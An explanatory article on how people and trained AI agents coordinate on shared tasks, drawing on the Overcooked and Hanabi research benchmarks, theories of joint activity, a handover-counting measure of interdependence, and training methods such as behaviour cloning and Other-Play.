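# Human-agent coordination: how people and learned agents work together on a shared task

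## The shared task, the learned agent and two test games

Human-agent coordination is joint work by a person and a trained computer system on one task. Both act on the task as it changes, and each adjusts to the other. The task can be playing a video game, writing a document or a computer program, or, some day, washing dishes. Researchers in machine learning, human-computer interaction and organisational psychology study how to train a system that works well with people it has never met, how the partners can make their intentions clear, and whether the pair achieves synergy, meaning that it does better than either the person or the system alone. Much of the evidence comes from small games because they have fixed rules and a score.

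One of these games takes place in a kitchen, drawn as a grid of squares and seen from above. A person steers one cook and a program steers the other. One soup is ready to serve, and a second pot still needs onions. Given where the cooks stand, the quickest plan is for the person to carry an onion to the second pot while the program's cook plates the soup and delivers it. But the person has also seen that the soup is ready and is already heading for a plate. If the program keeps to the quickest plan, both cooks fetch plates for the same soup and neither brings onions to the other pot. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses this scene to illustrate a coordination failure. Both cooks were able to make soup, but they started moving before anything had settled who would do which part.

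The program is a *learned agent*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and it can act on the task itself. Software that only displays messages such as "fetch an onion" does not qualify. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In the kitchen game, the policy takes in where both cooks stand, what they carry and what the pots contain, and returns a move or a probability for each possible move. In the mathematics below, a person's habits of play also count as a policy.

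Researchers usually train agents for these games by reinforcement learning, without giving them instructions for cooking. The agent tries actions and receives a number, the *reward*, when something worthwhile happens, such as a soup reaching the serving counter. The training procedure then adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

People are too slow and too few to control the other cook for this much practice, so the agent usually trains by *self-play*, in which copies of it control both cooks. The *partner* is whoever or whatever controls the other cook, whether a copy, a different program or a person. Agents trained by self-play tend to work extremely well with their copies but much less well with people.

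Conventions cause part of the trouble. A *convention* is one of several equally workable ways of acting or signalling, such as driving on the left, and it helps only if both partners use it. Carroll and colleagues saw another example in a ring-shaped kitchen, where self-play agents' policies usually fitted either clockwise or anticlockwise traffic on a given part of the job, but not both. People had no such preference, and the agents often kept walking into them until the person gave way. In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) had earlier discussed how a designer can impose a convention, much like a traffic law, or the agents can learn to coordinate.

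### Lateral work

Many people know AI systems as tools. The News International's *Claude can now edit your Google Docs without leaving file* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a user highlights a clumsy paragraph, asks Anthropic's Claude to tighten it, and the new version appears in the file. The user decides what to do and when. In the opposite arrangement, a person hands over a whole project, then supervises from a distance or checks the result. In *lateral* work, by contrast, both partners act on the task and either may take the lead.

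*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts the arrangements by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It follows one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through these roles. An operator plans the research and asks the agent for search terms or a summary. A collaborator edits a draft plan from the agent, then handles the hypotheses and data analysis while the agent reads reports. When the agent reports that a paywall blocks an article, the user decides to skip it. The collaborator can also rewrite the agent's findings or take over a task that has gone wrong. A consultant may be unable to do either, but can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes while the agent does the work.

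Of the five roles, the collaborator is the one that works as a peer. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of role as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer could make the same underlying model a tool, a partner or something close to a contractor.

### The cooperative Markov game

To compare agents, researchers need a definition of the shared task that leaves nothing to taste. Boutilier supplied an early one, the multiagent Markov decision process, in which several agents make a sequence of decisions and share one measure of success. The two-player version appears in Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, as a cooperative Markov game. It has these parts:

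- a set of states, $\mathcal{S}$. One state is a complete snapshot of the kitchen: both cooks' positions, what they hold, the contents of every pot, whatever lies on the counters;
- a set of actions for each player. In the kitchen the two sets are identical;
- a transition rule, $\mathcal{T}$, which takes the present state and both players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state;
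- one reward function, $R$, whose value both players receive;
- a rule for drawing the starting state, and a time limit, $H$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the two actions, however the players got there. Write $\pi_c$ for the policy of the agent (the "cooperator") and $\pi_p$ for the policy of its partner. The *expected return* of the pair is

$$J(\pi_c, \pi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t^c, a_t^p)\right].$$

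Each game begins with the two cooks in their starting places. At each time step, the agent's policy picks a move ($a_t^c$) and the person's policy picks another ($a_t^p$), both based on the current state of the kitchen ($s_t$). The pair earns 20 points if it serves a soup at that step and 0 if it doesn't, and the kitchen changes according to their moves. The points are added up when time runs out. Because both policies may involve chance, the expected return is the average total over many games, denoted by $\mathbb{E}$. A pair that serves eight soups in half its games and ten in the other half has an expected return of 180.

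The formula scores a pair of policies, so how good one policy is depends on its partner. Suppose that in the ring-shaped kitchen two clockwise walkers earn 180, two anticlockwise walkers also earn 180, and a mixed pair earns 40 (the numbers are invented). Self-play raises $J(\pi, \pi)$, where both players use the same policy. To work well with a person, an agent needs a high $J(\pi_c, \pi_p)$ for a $\pi_p$ that its training never included.

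### Overcooked: moving together against the clock

The kitchen comes from *Overcooked*, a commercial video game that Carroll and colleagues simplified for research. Their version has only onions, dishes and soups. Each player has six possible actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, and "interact", whose effect depends on the square in front of the cook. To make a soup, the players carry three onions to a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, put the soup in a dish and take it to the serving area. Every delivery earns both players the same 20 points. Dispensers never run out, so time limits how many soups the players can deliver.

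The cooks also get in each other's way. Under the collision rule in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), neither cook moves if both head for the same square at the same moment. If both policies keep repeating the same move, the cooks can block a corridor for the rest of the game.

Games are short. A game in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lasts 2,400 steps, or four minutes, which is long for the field. Many studies use games of 400 or 600 steps, which would take 40 or 60 seconds at the same speed.

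Five layouts have become standard. Carroll and colleagues designed most of them to test either movement or strategy, and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds detail on where bottlenecks tend to occur in each.

| Layout | The kitchen | What makes it difficult |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | One small space with a single pot | Staying out of the way while keeping the pot in use |
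| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a kitchen; one is nearer the onions, the other nearer the serving area | Taking the work that suits one's own side |
| Coordination Ring | Narrow corridors in a ring | Walking in compatible directions |
| Forced Coordination | A divided kitchen in which neither cook can serve a soup alone | Agreeing on roles and handing things over |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring with narrow passages | Discovering that onions can go over the counter instead of around it |

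Self-play agents that Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained for *OvercookedV2* averaged about 259 points, or roughly thirteen soups, per game in Cramped Room when paired with copies of themselves.

Overcooked isolates joint movement under time pressure. It is a weaker test of communication than its popularity might suggest (Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it to study work with unfamiliar partners). Gessler and colleagues point out that both players see the whole kitchen. In principle, each could work out every best joint plan from the current state and follow one without communicating, and the pair would fail only if their chosen plans clashed immediately. They also attribute most failures between separately trained agents in this game to states the agents never encountered in training, rather than to incompatible conventions. A good Overcooked score is therefore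 some evidence of an agent's robustness and timing, but little evidence of its ability to signal.

### Hanabi: saying a lot with very little

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards.

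On a turn, a player does one of three things:

- *Give a hint.* The player names a colour or a rank and points to all the partner's cards that match it. This uses up one of eight information tokens, which the team shares.
- *Discard a card.* This recovers a token, and the player draws a replacement.
- *Play a card.* If it comes next on its colour's stack, it goes there, and a completed stack also returns a token. If it doesn't fit, the card is lost and the team loses one of its three lives.

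The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has had one last turn. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so a perfect score is 25. Under the published rules, losing the third life reduces the score to zero, but much of the research counts the points earned up to then. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calls these methods strict and partial scoring, respectively. This difference alone may make averages from different papers incomparable.

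The limited supply of hint tokens makes the game hard. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints: eight from the opening supply, up to 17 from discards and four from completed stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). Although one hint can cover several cards, 29 are too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team must identify, so good players infer more from a hint than it literally contains. Suppose a player learns that one card is red but not what rank it is. If the red stack is empty, the player can reason that the partner was unlikely to use a token on a useless card, conclude that this one is probably a red 1, and play it without being told the rank.

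Agents trained together develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. This convention works well for the pair, but a new partner would not guess it.

The Markov game needs one addition to cover Hanabi. Each player gets only a partial *observation* of the state, so a policy has to work from the history of those observations. Hanabi has no corridors or clock, and players take turns. They still have to coordinate, but they can signal very little information to each other, and every move depends heavily on what the other player has done or will do.

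### Documents, code and design files

Agents built on language models have extended the study of human-agent coordination beyond games. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a paper or analyse a table of data. Both can edit text in a shared editor, and in the data task they also share a code notebook. Either can act or send a message without waiting for a turn. Some things, such as the travel search window, stay private, much as a hand does in Hanabi.

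Some commercial software also lets a person and an agent work on the same document. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the "canvas" layout of products such as ChatGPT Canvas, with a conversation on one side and an editable document or program on the other. The person can edit the work directly, and the agent can observe those edits and respond. GeekRadar's *AWS Quick puts an agent inside the document* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to give its Quick agent a visible cursor and let it leave comments and make tracked edits in a file that a colleague also has open. Amazon announced the feature on 30 November 2026, with a preview of the document editor due in December.

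In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an agent and a professional designer share one canvas in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The first version of their agent sometimes misread or undid changes that the designer made while it was working. This is a kind of collision, but no rule determines what should happen next.

Games leave out much of this. First, a game's goal is clear and fixed. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who at first relies on a coding assistant's suggestions for speed, grows cautious after some wrong ones and starts to prefer explanations, then relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. In the paper's formalism, the reward at each step depends on the whole history of the interaction, the current context and the two partners' actions. The kitchen's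 $R$ does not depend on this history, so a soup earns 20 points however the cooks have worked together so far.

A travel plan or a web page also has no rule for when it is finished or how many points it is worth. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that open-ended courses of action and changing objectives can make a person and an agent diverge over time, even if they started with the same understanding of the work.

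*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on a study in which people played two games of Hanabi with each partner. It rates the play as highly interdependent, but finds that such brief play resembles a long partnership only to a limited extent, because in a long partnership the tasks vary and the partners have months to get used to each other.

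## What separates coordination from taking turns

Researchers study coordination using both Overcooked, in which players act simultaneously, and Hanabi, in which they take turns. A person questioning a chatbot also takes turns with it, but that seems like a different sort of exchange, and turn-taking alone can't explain the difference. Organisation theorists, psychologists, philosophers and engineers have all tried to define joint work, and their accounts overlap enough to provide a usable test.

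### Four accounts of joint work

Malone and Crowston (1994) give the broadest account in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, where they define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". By this definition, activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. Two activities may need the same limited resource, or one may produce something that the other uses. They may also have to happen at the same time, or be parts of a larger task that somebody has to divide. Each kind of dependency has its usual remedies. For example, three workers who need one machine can use it in order of arrival, keep to fixed time slots, let a manager decide or bid for it. The kitchen game has several of these dependencies. A narrow corridor is a shared resource, and an onion has to reach the pot before anyone can cook it.

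Malone and Crowston's definition is too broad for human-agent work. They intend it to cover competitors in a market and programs running in parallel on a computer. It also covers the workers queuing for the machine, who need not share a goal or think about each other.

*Social Actions, Social Commitments*, by the psychologist Herbert Clark (2006), uses the term *joint activity* when at least two participants coordinate in pursuit of goals they believe they share. Clark's main example is a pair he calls Ann and Burton, who took about 15 minutes to assemble a television stand from a kit. He picks out five paired actions in one 20-second stretch, including one in which Burton holds a side piece steady while Ann fixes a crosspiece to it. Each does this because of what the other is doing, and neither can safely stop without warning.

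Much of what Ann and Burton do is organize the assembly rather than carry it out. Ann holds out a screw and asks whether Burton wants to put the screws in, and he reaches for it. Clark calls this a proposal and its uptake. Burton could also have changed the proposal, turned it down or ignored it. The two settle who does what, when and where through such exchanges, but they leave much unsaid. Once Ann has inserted one peg, both assume that she will insert the next. They can safely assume this because it is part of their *common ground*, which is what partners know, and know each other to know, about the task and one another.

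In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, "shared cooperative activity" requires more than a common goal. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, illustrates the account with two flatmates cleaning their living room. Both are committed to the joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to help each other. Their individual plans also have to mesh. If one will use only ecological cleaning products and the other insists on the cheap ones already in the cupboard, they can't carry out both plans, even though they both want a clean room.

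Suppose the flatmates agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening. Their plans mesh, but each does a share without checking on the other. Bratman calls this "prepackaged cooperation" and does not count it as full cooperation. In full cooperation, one flatmate sees that the vacuuming is nearly done and starts to fill the mop bucket. Bratman also limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. This excludes an orchestra following its conductor and makes the account a good match for lateral work.

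It is less clear that a learned agent can meet a condition about intentions. Philosophers have mostly explained joint action through intentions that the participants share, and after four decades they still disagree about what those are. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2022), in *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly*, suspect that this approach itself may cause the disagreement. Anyone evaluating an agent has a more practical reason to leave the matter open, because researchers can observe whether the agent changes course when its partner does, even if they haven't decided whether it intends anything.

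In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) say that participants in joint activity enter a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement to work together and prevent breakdowns. They must also be able to predict each other, redirect each other as conditions change, and maintain common ground. To keep the compact in place, partners have to repair misunderstandings when they notice them and signal if they intend to drop out.

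An example from aviation shows why coordination requires more than ability at the task. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate, and the crew may not notice the problem until the system nears the limit of what it can correct. They then take over late and unprepared. The automation flew the aircraft competently until then, but it did not give the crew the information they needed to anticipate the handover.

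Klein and colleagues also point out that these requirements can conflict. The more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the harder it may be for the operator to predict, and the less willing the operator may be to adapt in turn.

### A working test

Three questions about behaviour capture most of what these accounts have in common:

- **Forecast.** Does each partner's choice depend on what the other is likely to do next?
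- **Initiative.** Can either partner start something, interrupt it or repair a mistake?
- **Revision.** Does the plan change when the partner or the world does?

The forecast question is based on mutual predictability and on the way Ann and Burton time their actions to each other. The question about initiative is based on Clark's proposals and on Klein and colleagues' requirement of directability. Revision is what Bratman calls responsiveness in action, which prepackaged cooperation lacks.

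A learned agent can count as forecasting its partner's actions without a separate prediction module, since its policy may have learned what to expect from the partner during training. In a cooking task, a researcher can test for this by turning the other cook from the onions towards the plates, keeping the rest of the kitchen the same, and checking whether the agent's next move changes.

An expectation can also be wrong. The self-play agents that blocked people in the ring-shaped kitchen acted on something like a forecast, but it was more accurate for copies of themselves than for people, and the agents failed to revise it.

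Suppose a person asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, reads it and asks for a version without cream. Each message depends on the one before, and the chatbot revises the recipe on request. But neither side needs to predict much, since each can wait to see what the other has written. The person also has more initiative, because they can begin, stop or change the subject, while an ordinary chatbot replies when it receives a message. Models that listen while speaking have more room to take the initiative.

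Clark would say that a person making soup and a chatbot answering their questions are coordinating their conversation. In his view, even understanding an utterance takes joint effort by speaker and listener, and a chatbot that asks which soup the person means is helping to repair the conversation. But the two are not coordinating on the soup, because the person chops, stirs and tastes alone.

Someone asks an agent to compile a table of suppliers overnight and goes to bed. Malone and Crowston would see a dependency here, because the person needs the table in the morning. The agent may also revise its plan when a website is down. But overnight it has no partner whose moves it must forecast, and the person can't redirect it or answer questions while asleep. This is close to the flatmates' split between morning and evening. If the person stays up and edits the table while the agent fills it in,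 the same job starts to require coordination.

Two cooks passing dishes are coordinating rather than just taking turns, because each adjusts to what the other is doing. One cook puts a clean dish on the counter because the other is watching the pot and will soon need it. If the second cook goes to the dish dispenser instead, the first can pick the dish up again and plate the soup herself. Either cook can start the passing, stop it or correct a mistake, and a blocked corridor changes both their plans.

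If each of these cooks had a complete kitchen behind a wall, the answers would be no, even though both would still be cooking at the same time. Simultaneous action is therefore not sufficient for coordination. Hanabi, where players take turns, shows that it isn't necessary either. Players choose each hint by predicting how their partner will interpret it. They can't interrupt a move, but they can use their next turn to prevent a mistake or start on a different stack. If the deck runs low or an important card is discarded, both players have to reconsider their plans.

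The result of the test is usually a matter of degree. An agent may respond to its partner's position but ignore what the partner carries, or accept corrections but never offer one. Researchers therefore need a countable measure to compare agents.

### Counting who relied on whom

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count *interdependence*, the degree to which one partner's actions rely on what the other has done or will do. They start from a record of a finished game and rewrite each action in the style of STRIPS, a notation that researchers in automated planning have used since 1971. An action $a$ has three parts:

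- $\text{pre}(a)$, the facts that must be true before a player can take it;
- $\text{add}(a)$, the facts it makes true;
- $\text{del}(a)$, the facts it makes false.

To put an onion on a counter, for instance, a cook must be holding the onion and the counter must be empty. Afterwards, the onion is on the counter and the cook is no longer holding it.

An interdependence is a pair of actions by different partners in which the earlier one supplies what the later one needs. If partner $j$ acts at time $t_0$ and partner $i$ acts $k$ steps later, the condition is

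$$\text{add}(a_j^{t_0}) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i^{t_0+k}), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Partner $j$ is the giver and partner $i$ the receiver. Read literally, the formula requires every new fact the giver's action creates to be one of the receiver's preconditions. The accompanying software only requires one precondition to match an effect of the other player's earlier actions that still holds.

Some handovers are useless, so Biswas and colleagues call an interdependence *constructive* only if it meets two conditions. First, the object must end up in the goal, which here means in a soup that somebody delivers. Second, the object must not go in a loop, so the giver must not get it back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

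A short invented game in Counter Circuit shows how the counting works.

| Step | Cook | Action | Needed beforehand | Made true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Person | Puts onion A on the counter | Person holds A; counter is empty | A is on the counter |
| 4 | Agent | Picks up A | A is on the counter | Agent holds A |
| 7 | Agent | Puts A in the pot | Agent holds A | A is in the pot |
| 9 | Person | Puts onion B on the counter | Person holds B; counter is empty | B is on the counter |
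| 12 | Agent | Picks up B | B is on the counter | Agent holds B |
| 14 | Agent | Puts B back on the counter | Agent holds B; counter is empty | B is on the counter |
| 17 | Person | Picks up B | B is on the counter | Person holds B |
| 21 | Person | Puts B in the pot | Person holds B | B is in the pot |
| 25 | Person | Puts onion C on the counter | Person holds C; counter is empty | C is on the counter |
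| 30 | Agent | Puts onion D, from the dispenser, in the pot | Agent holds D | D is in the pot |

The agent then waits for the soup, plates it and serves it.

Onion A gives one constructive interdependence. The person's action at step 1 made the agent's action at step 4 possible, and the onion passed only from the person to the agent and ended in the soup. The agent's actions at steps 4 and 7 also depend on each other, but they don't count because the same partner took both.

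Onion B gives two interdependences, one at steps 9 and 12 and the other at steps 14 and 17. Neither is constructive, even though B eventually reached the soup, because the person got the same raw onion back. Onion C is what Biswas and colleagues call a trigger, an action that could have started an interdependence, but the agent never acted on it. In total, there is one constructive handover, two pointless ones and one unused offer. The pair earns 20 points, the same as if the agent had made the soup alone.

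### High scores with little cooperation

Biswas and colleagues applied this measure to four agents, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, which had all trained with varied populations of artificial partners so that they could work with strangers. They tested the agents in Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other to make soup, and in Counter Circuit, where either cook can make it alone.

Each agent played with a copy of itself, with a scripted cook, with *human proxies* (models trained to imitate recorded human play) and with people. The researchers recruited 36 students, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. Most had never played Overcooked. After a practice round, each participant played 16 rounds of up to 60 seconds with the trained agents.

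These are the averages for the teams with a human player. "Unused" is the share of the person's triggers that the agent did not use.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive | Unused | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive | Unused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.87 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.00 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.10 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.55 | 12.05 | 41% |
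| FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.34 | 7.06 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation only where the task requires cooperation.

The 0.81 is less informative than it may seem, because counting constructive interdependences in Forced Coordination is nearly the same as counting soups. Three onions and a dish have to cross the counter for each soup, and at 20 points a soup, every row of the table shows almost exactly four constructive interdependences per soup. The result from Counter Circuit is more informative. COLE's teams there served nearly four soups a round and made about one constructive handover for every two soups, while FCP's teams scored lowest and had the most handovers per soup.

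Other pairings show more clearly that score and interdependence are separate. When COLE and HSP each played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, both pairs earned 120 points, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and the HSP pair 1.82. With human proxies, MEP earned 140 points with 1.05 constructive interdependences and COLE earned 100 with 7.52, so someone who saw only the scores would rank MEP as the better partner.

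The measure records an offer even when a cook puts an onion down just to free a hand, so an unused trigger isn't always a missed chance to cooperate. Even in Forced Coordination, where the cooks need handovers, the agents left about 40 per cent of the person's triggers unused. That figure is a fairer baseline than zero for the 70 to 98 per cent in Counter Circuit, though the gap is still large.

We know what the scripted cook wanted because it followed a fixed plan in Counter Circuit. It put onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. If both cooks had kept to this plan, they would have reached 4.43 constructive interdependences with COLE as the agent and 6.59 with MEP. The actual figures were 0.60 for COLE and 0.83 for MEP (the paper's text gives 1.83 for MEP, which would still be far short). HSP and FCP accepted none of the scripted cook's offers over 50 games.

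People rated the agents more favorably than we would expect from these numbers. After rounds in Counter Circuit, their average rating on a five-point scale was 3.33 for the statement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 for the statement that the partner had tried to work with them. Both averages are slightly but reliably above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a warning about questionnaires, since players may feel that a partner is cooperating even when there are few handovers.

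The ratings could equally reflect cooperation that the measure misses. A cook who steps aside in a corridor, or leaves a pot to a partner who is nearer, responds to that partner without handing anything over. In Malone and Crowston's terms, the measure covers cases where one activity produces what another uses. It largely leaves out the sharing of space and equipment, which is much of the difficulty in a cramped kitchen. It can also make the opposite error, recording a constructive interdependence when one cook abandons an onion and the other happens to find it, even though neither predicted what the other would do.

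### When working alone is good enough

A more basic objection to reading these results as a failure is that each cook in Counter Circuit can make soup without help, so perhaps each should. A handover can mean waiting, and it fails if the other cook doesn't come. Klein and colleagues warn that coordination takes time and effort, and that partners should keep both low. An agent that ignores the onions on the counter may therefore have found a more efficient way to work.

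One experiment by Biswas and colleagues gives the objection some support. They retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with a bonus for constructive interdependence:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + 0.3 \times r_{\text{teaming}}.$$

Over five million time steps, interdependence rose steadily in all three, while the reward for soup stayed about the same as in ordinary training. Biswas and colleagues present this as cooperation gained without hurting task performance, but the extra handovers also produced no noticeable extra soup. Passing onions over the counter is supposed to be the quicker plan in this kitchen, so if the agents had learned to do it well, their scores should have gone up. These results come from training curves, which don't show whether people would do better with the retrained agents.

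The games with the scripted cook are evidence against the objection. The agents could still have fetched onions from the dispensers and made soup alone, and two HSP agents together had earned 120 points in the same kitchen. Paired with a cook who only put onions on the counter, HSP and FCP earned nothing, while COLE and MEP earned 36 and 43 points. Whatever exactly went wrong, these agents' independent routine depended on a partner with a compatible routine.

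As the objection implies, handovers aren't good in themselves, and a low count is no defect when both cooks prefer to work separately. But the score still doesn't measure coordination. The useful ability is to join a partner's plan when doing so helps and otherwise leave it alone, which a single average over many games can't show. In a better test, the partner would work alone for the first half of a game and pass onions in the second. An agent that coordinates should start picking up the onions soon after the switch, and if passing is quicker, the pair should then make soups faster.

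## Training an agent to work with people it has never met

In a simple game, two players each press button A or B without seeing the other's choice, and they score a point if their choices match. Self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, solves this game easily. If both copies happen to press A slightly more often than B early in training, pressing A earns slightly more. Training therefore makes A more likely, and before long both copies press it every time. In a second training run, the copies may happen to press B more often at first and settle on B instead.

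Each agent now matches its own copy in every game, but agents from two separate runs match only half the time on average. That average is misleading because any given pair matches either always or never, depending on whether both agents settled on the same button. Nothing in either policy would make it switch. In the notation of the Markov game, $J(\pi_1, \pi_1)$ and $J(\pi_2, \pi_2)$ are both 1, while $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is either 1 or 0, and nobody could tell which from the training scores.

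*Zero-shot coordination* means working well from the first encounter with a partner never met in training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define it more strictly as a problem for several designers who build agents separately and can't agree on strategies beforehand, as when cars from different firms meet in traffic. The designers have to find a training method that works well for all of them if they all use it.

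The usual test is *cross-play*, in which researchers train several agents with the same method from different random starting points, then pair them with each other. This takes few resources and needs no human players. Hu and colleagues argue that an agent that can't work with others trained the same way is unlikely to work with people.

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it fails to prepare agents for partners they have never met. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by what each copy gains from changing how it plays. In a competitive game, a copy gains by exploiting the other's habits, so both keep running into new styles of play. In a shared game, once the copies agree on a button, neither gains by trying the other button, so they stop seeing new styles.

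### When a partner's mistake hurts

Carroll and colleagues gave another reason in 2019, using two small games in which first an agent and then a person chooses left or right. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the person's best reply, so it goes right, which guarantees it at least 3 points. If the person then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

In the shared game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because a good reply from the person would give them both 8. If the person makes a mistake there, they both get 1, the worst result in the game. An agent that overestimates its partner can therefore end up with a bad result, whereas overestimating an opponent is safe.

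The agent could avoid this by choosing a less ambitious branch when its partner is likely to make a mistake, but it needs some idea of what people do to judge when that is.

### Training with an imitation of people

Carroll and colleagues got this from recordings. They had pairs of people play Overcooked over the web, discarded very poor games and kept between 12 and 17 for each layout. They split these into two sets and trained an imitator on each by *behaviour cloning*, which fits a policy to the moves people made in the recorded states. One imitator, $\pi_{BC}$, served as a training partner. The other was the human proxy for testing, so the agent never practised with the model that would test it. The objective was

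$$\max_{\pi_c} J(\pi_c, \pi_{BC}).$$

In practice, the agent started with ordinary self-play, and the researchers gradually replaced its copy with the imitator.

When paired with the human proxy, self-play agents struggled to match even a plain imitator, while agents trained with $\pi_{BC}$ did much better. The researchers then recruited 60 people, who each played all five layouts with one type of agent. In three layouts, agents trained with $\pi_{BC}$ did better than both self-play agents and agents from a jointly trained population. In the other two, they did about as well as the better of those two types.

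The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when somebody was standing in it. People could learn to keep out of the way, but the proxy couldn't. Some rigid habits are harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it for a soup while the person filled the bottom one.

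The imitators sometimes repeated a useless move or kept walking into each other, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitators played much worse than people, and the agents trained with them also did less well. The team also tested a planning program that chose its moves using a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the proxy but got stuck in loops when it used the other imitator as its model. Training with a rough imitation of people seems to help, but planning with one can make an agent play worse.

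### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' method, *Other-Play*, needs no recordings. It is easiest to understand through a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 if it is the tenth.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 when both players choose the same one, because the tenth pays only 0.9. But nothing distinguishes the nine, so a stranger who also wants the full point will pick the same one only one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. If both strangers see this, they pull the tenth lever and get 0.9, but methods that maximise a team's score with itself would never choose that lever.

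Other-Play reaches the tenth lever by using *symmetries*, ways of relabelling a game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping levers 2 and 5 is a symmetry, but swapping levers 2 and 10 isn't, because they pay different amounts. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries and $\phi$ is one of them, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right].$$

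In each training game, the two copies play with randomly drawn lever labels, so one copy's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. Agreeing on lever 3 therefore doesn't help them, but they can still both choose lever 10, whose label never changes.

This doesn't solve the two-button game. Suppose an agent presses A with probability $p$. Two copies match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ when the labels agree and $2p(1-p)$ when they are swapped. These average to one half for any $p$. Other-Play can find a non-arbitrary choice only if the game already has one. People often get round this by using shared associations, for example when friends who have lost each other in New York have to guess where to meet, but Other-Play leaves such associations out.

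In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable. Each copy therefore trains with its own random recolouring of the deck, which makes it hard to give "red" a secret meaning. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to an existing self-play method called SAD. They also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown. They trained 12 agents of each kind, which got these average scores out of 25:

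| Training | With its own training partner | In cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAD alone | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four kinds look equally good in self-play. Used alone, card prediction helped slightly more than Other-Play, perhaps because it encourages agents to rely on what they know about the cards. Other-Play doesn't eliminate every private code. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all colours alike, so it still works however the colours are swapped.

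Twenty members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts, then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second, under partial scoring. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting points, close to the 22.07 in the table, yet people scored almost seven points less with it than with the Other-Play agent. This shows that a good cross-play score, though it may be necessary, isn't enough for an agent to work well with people.

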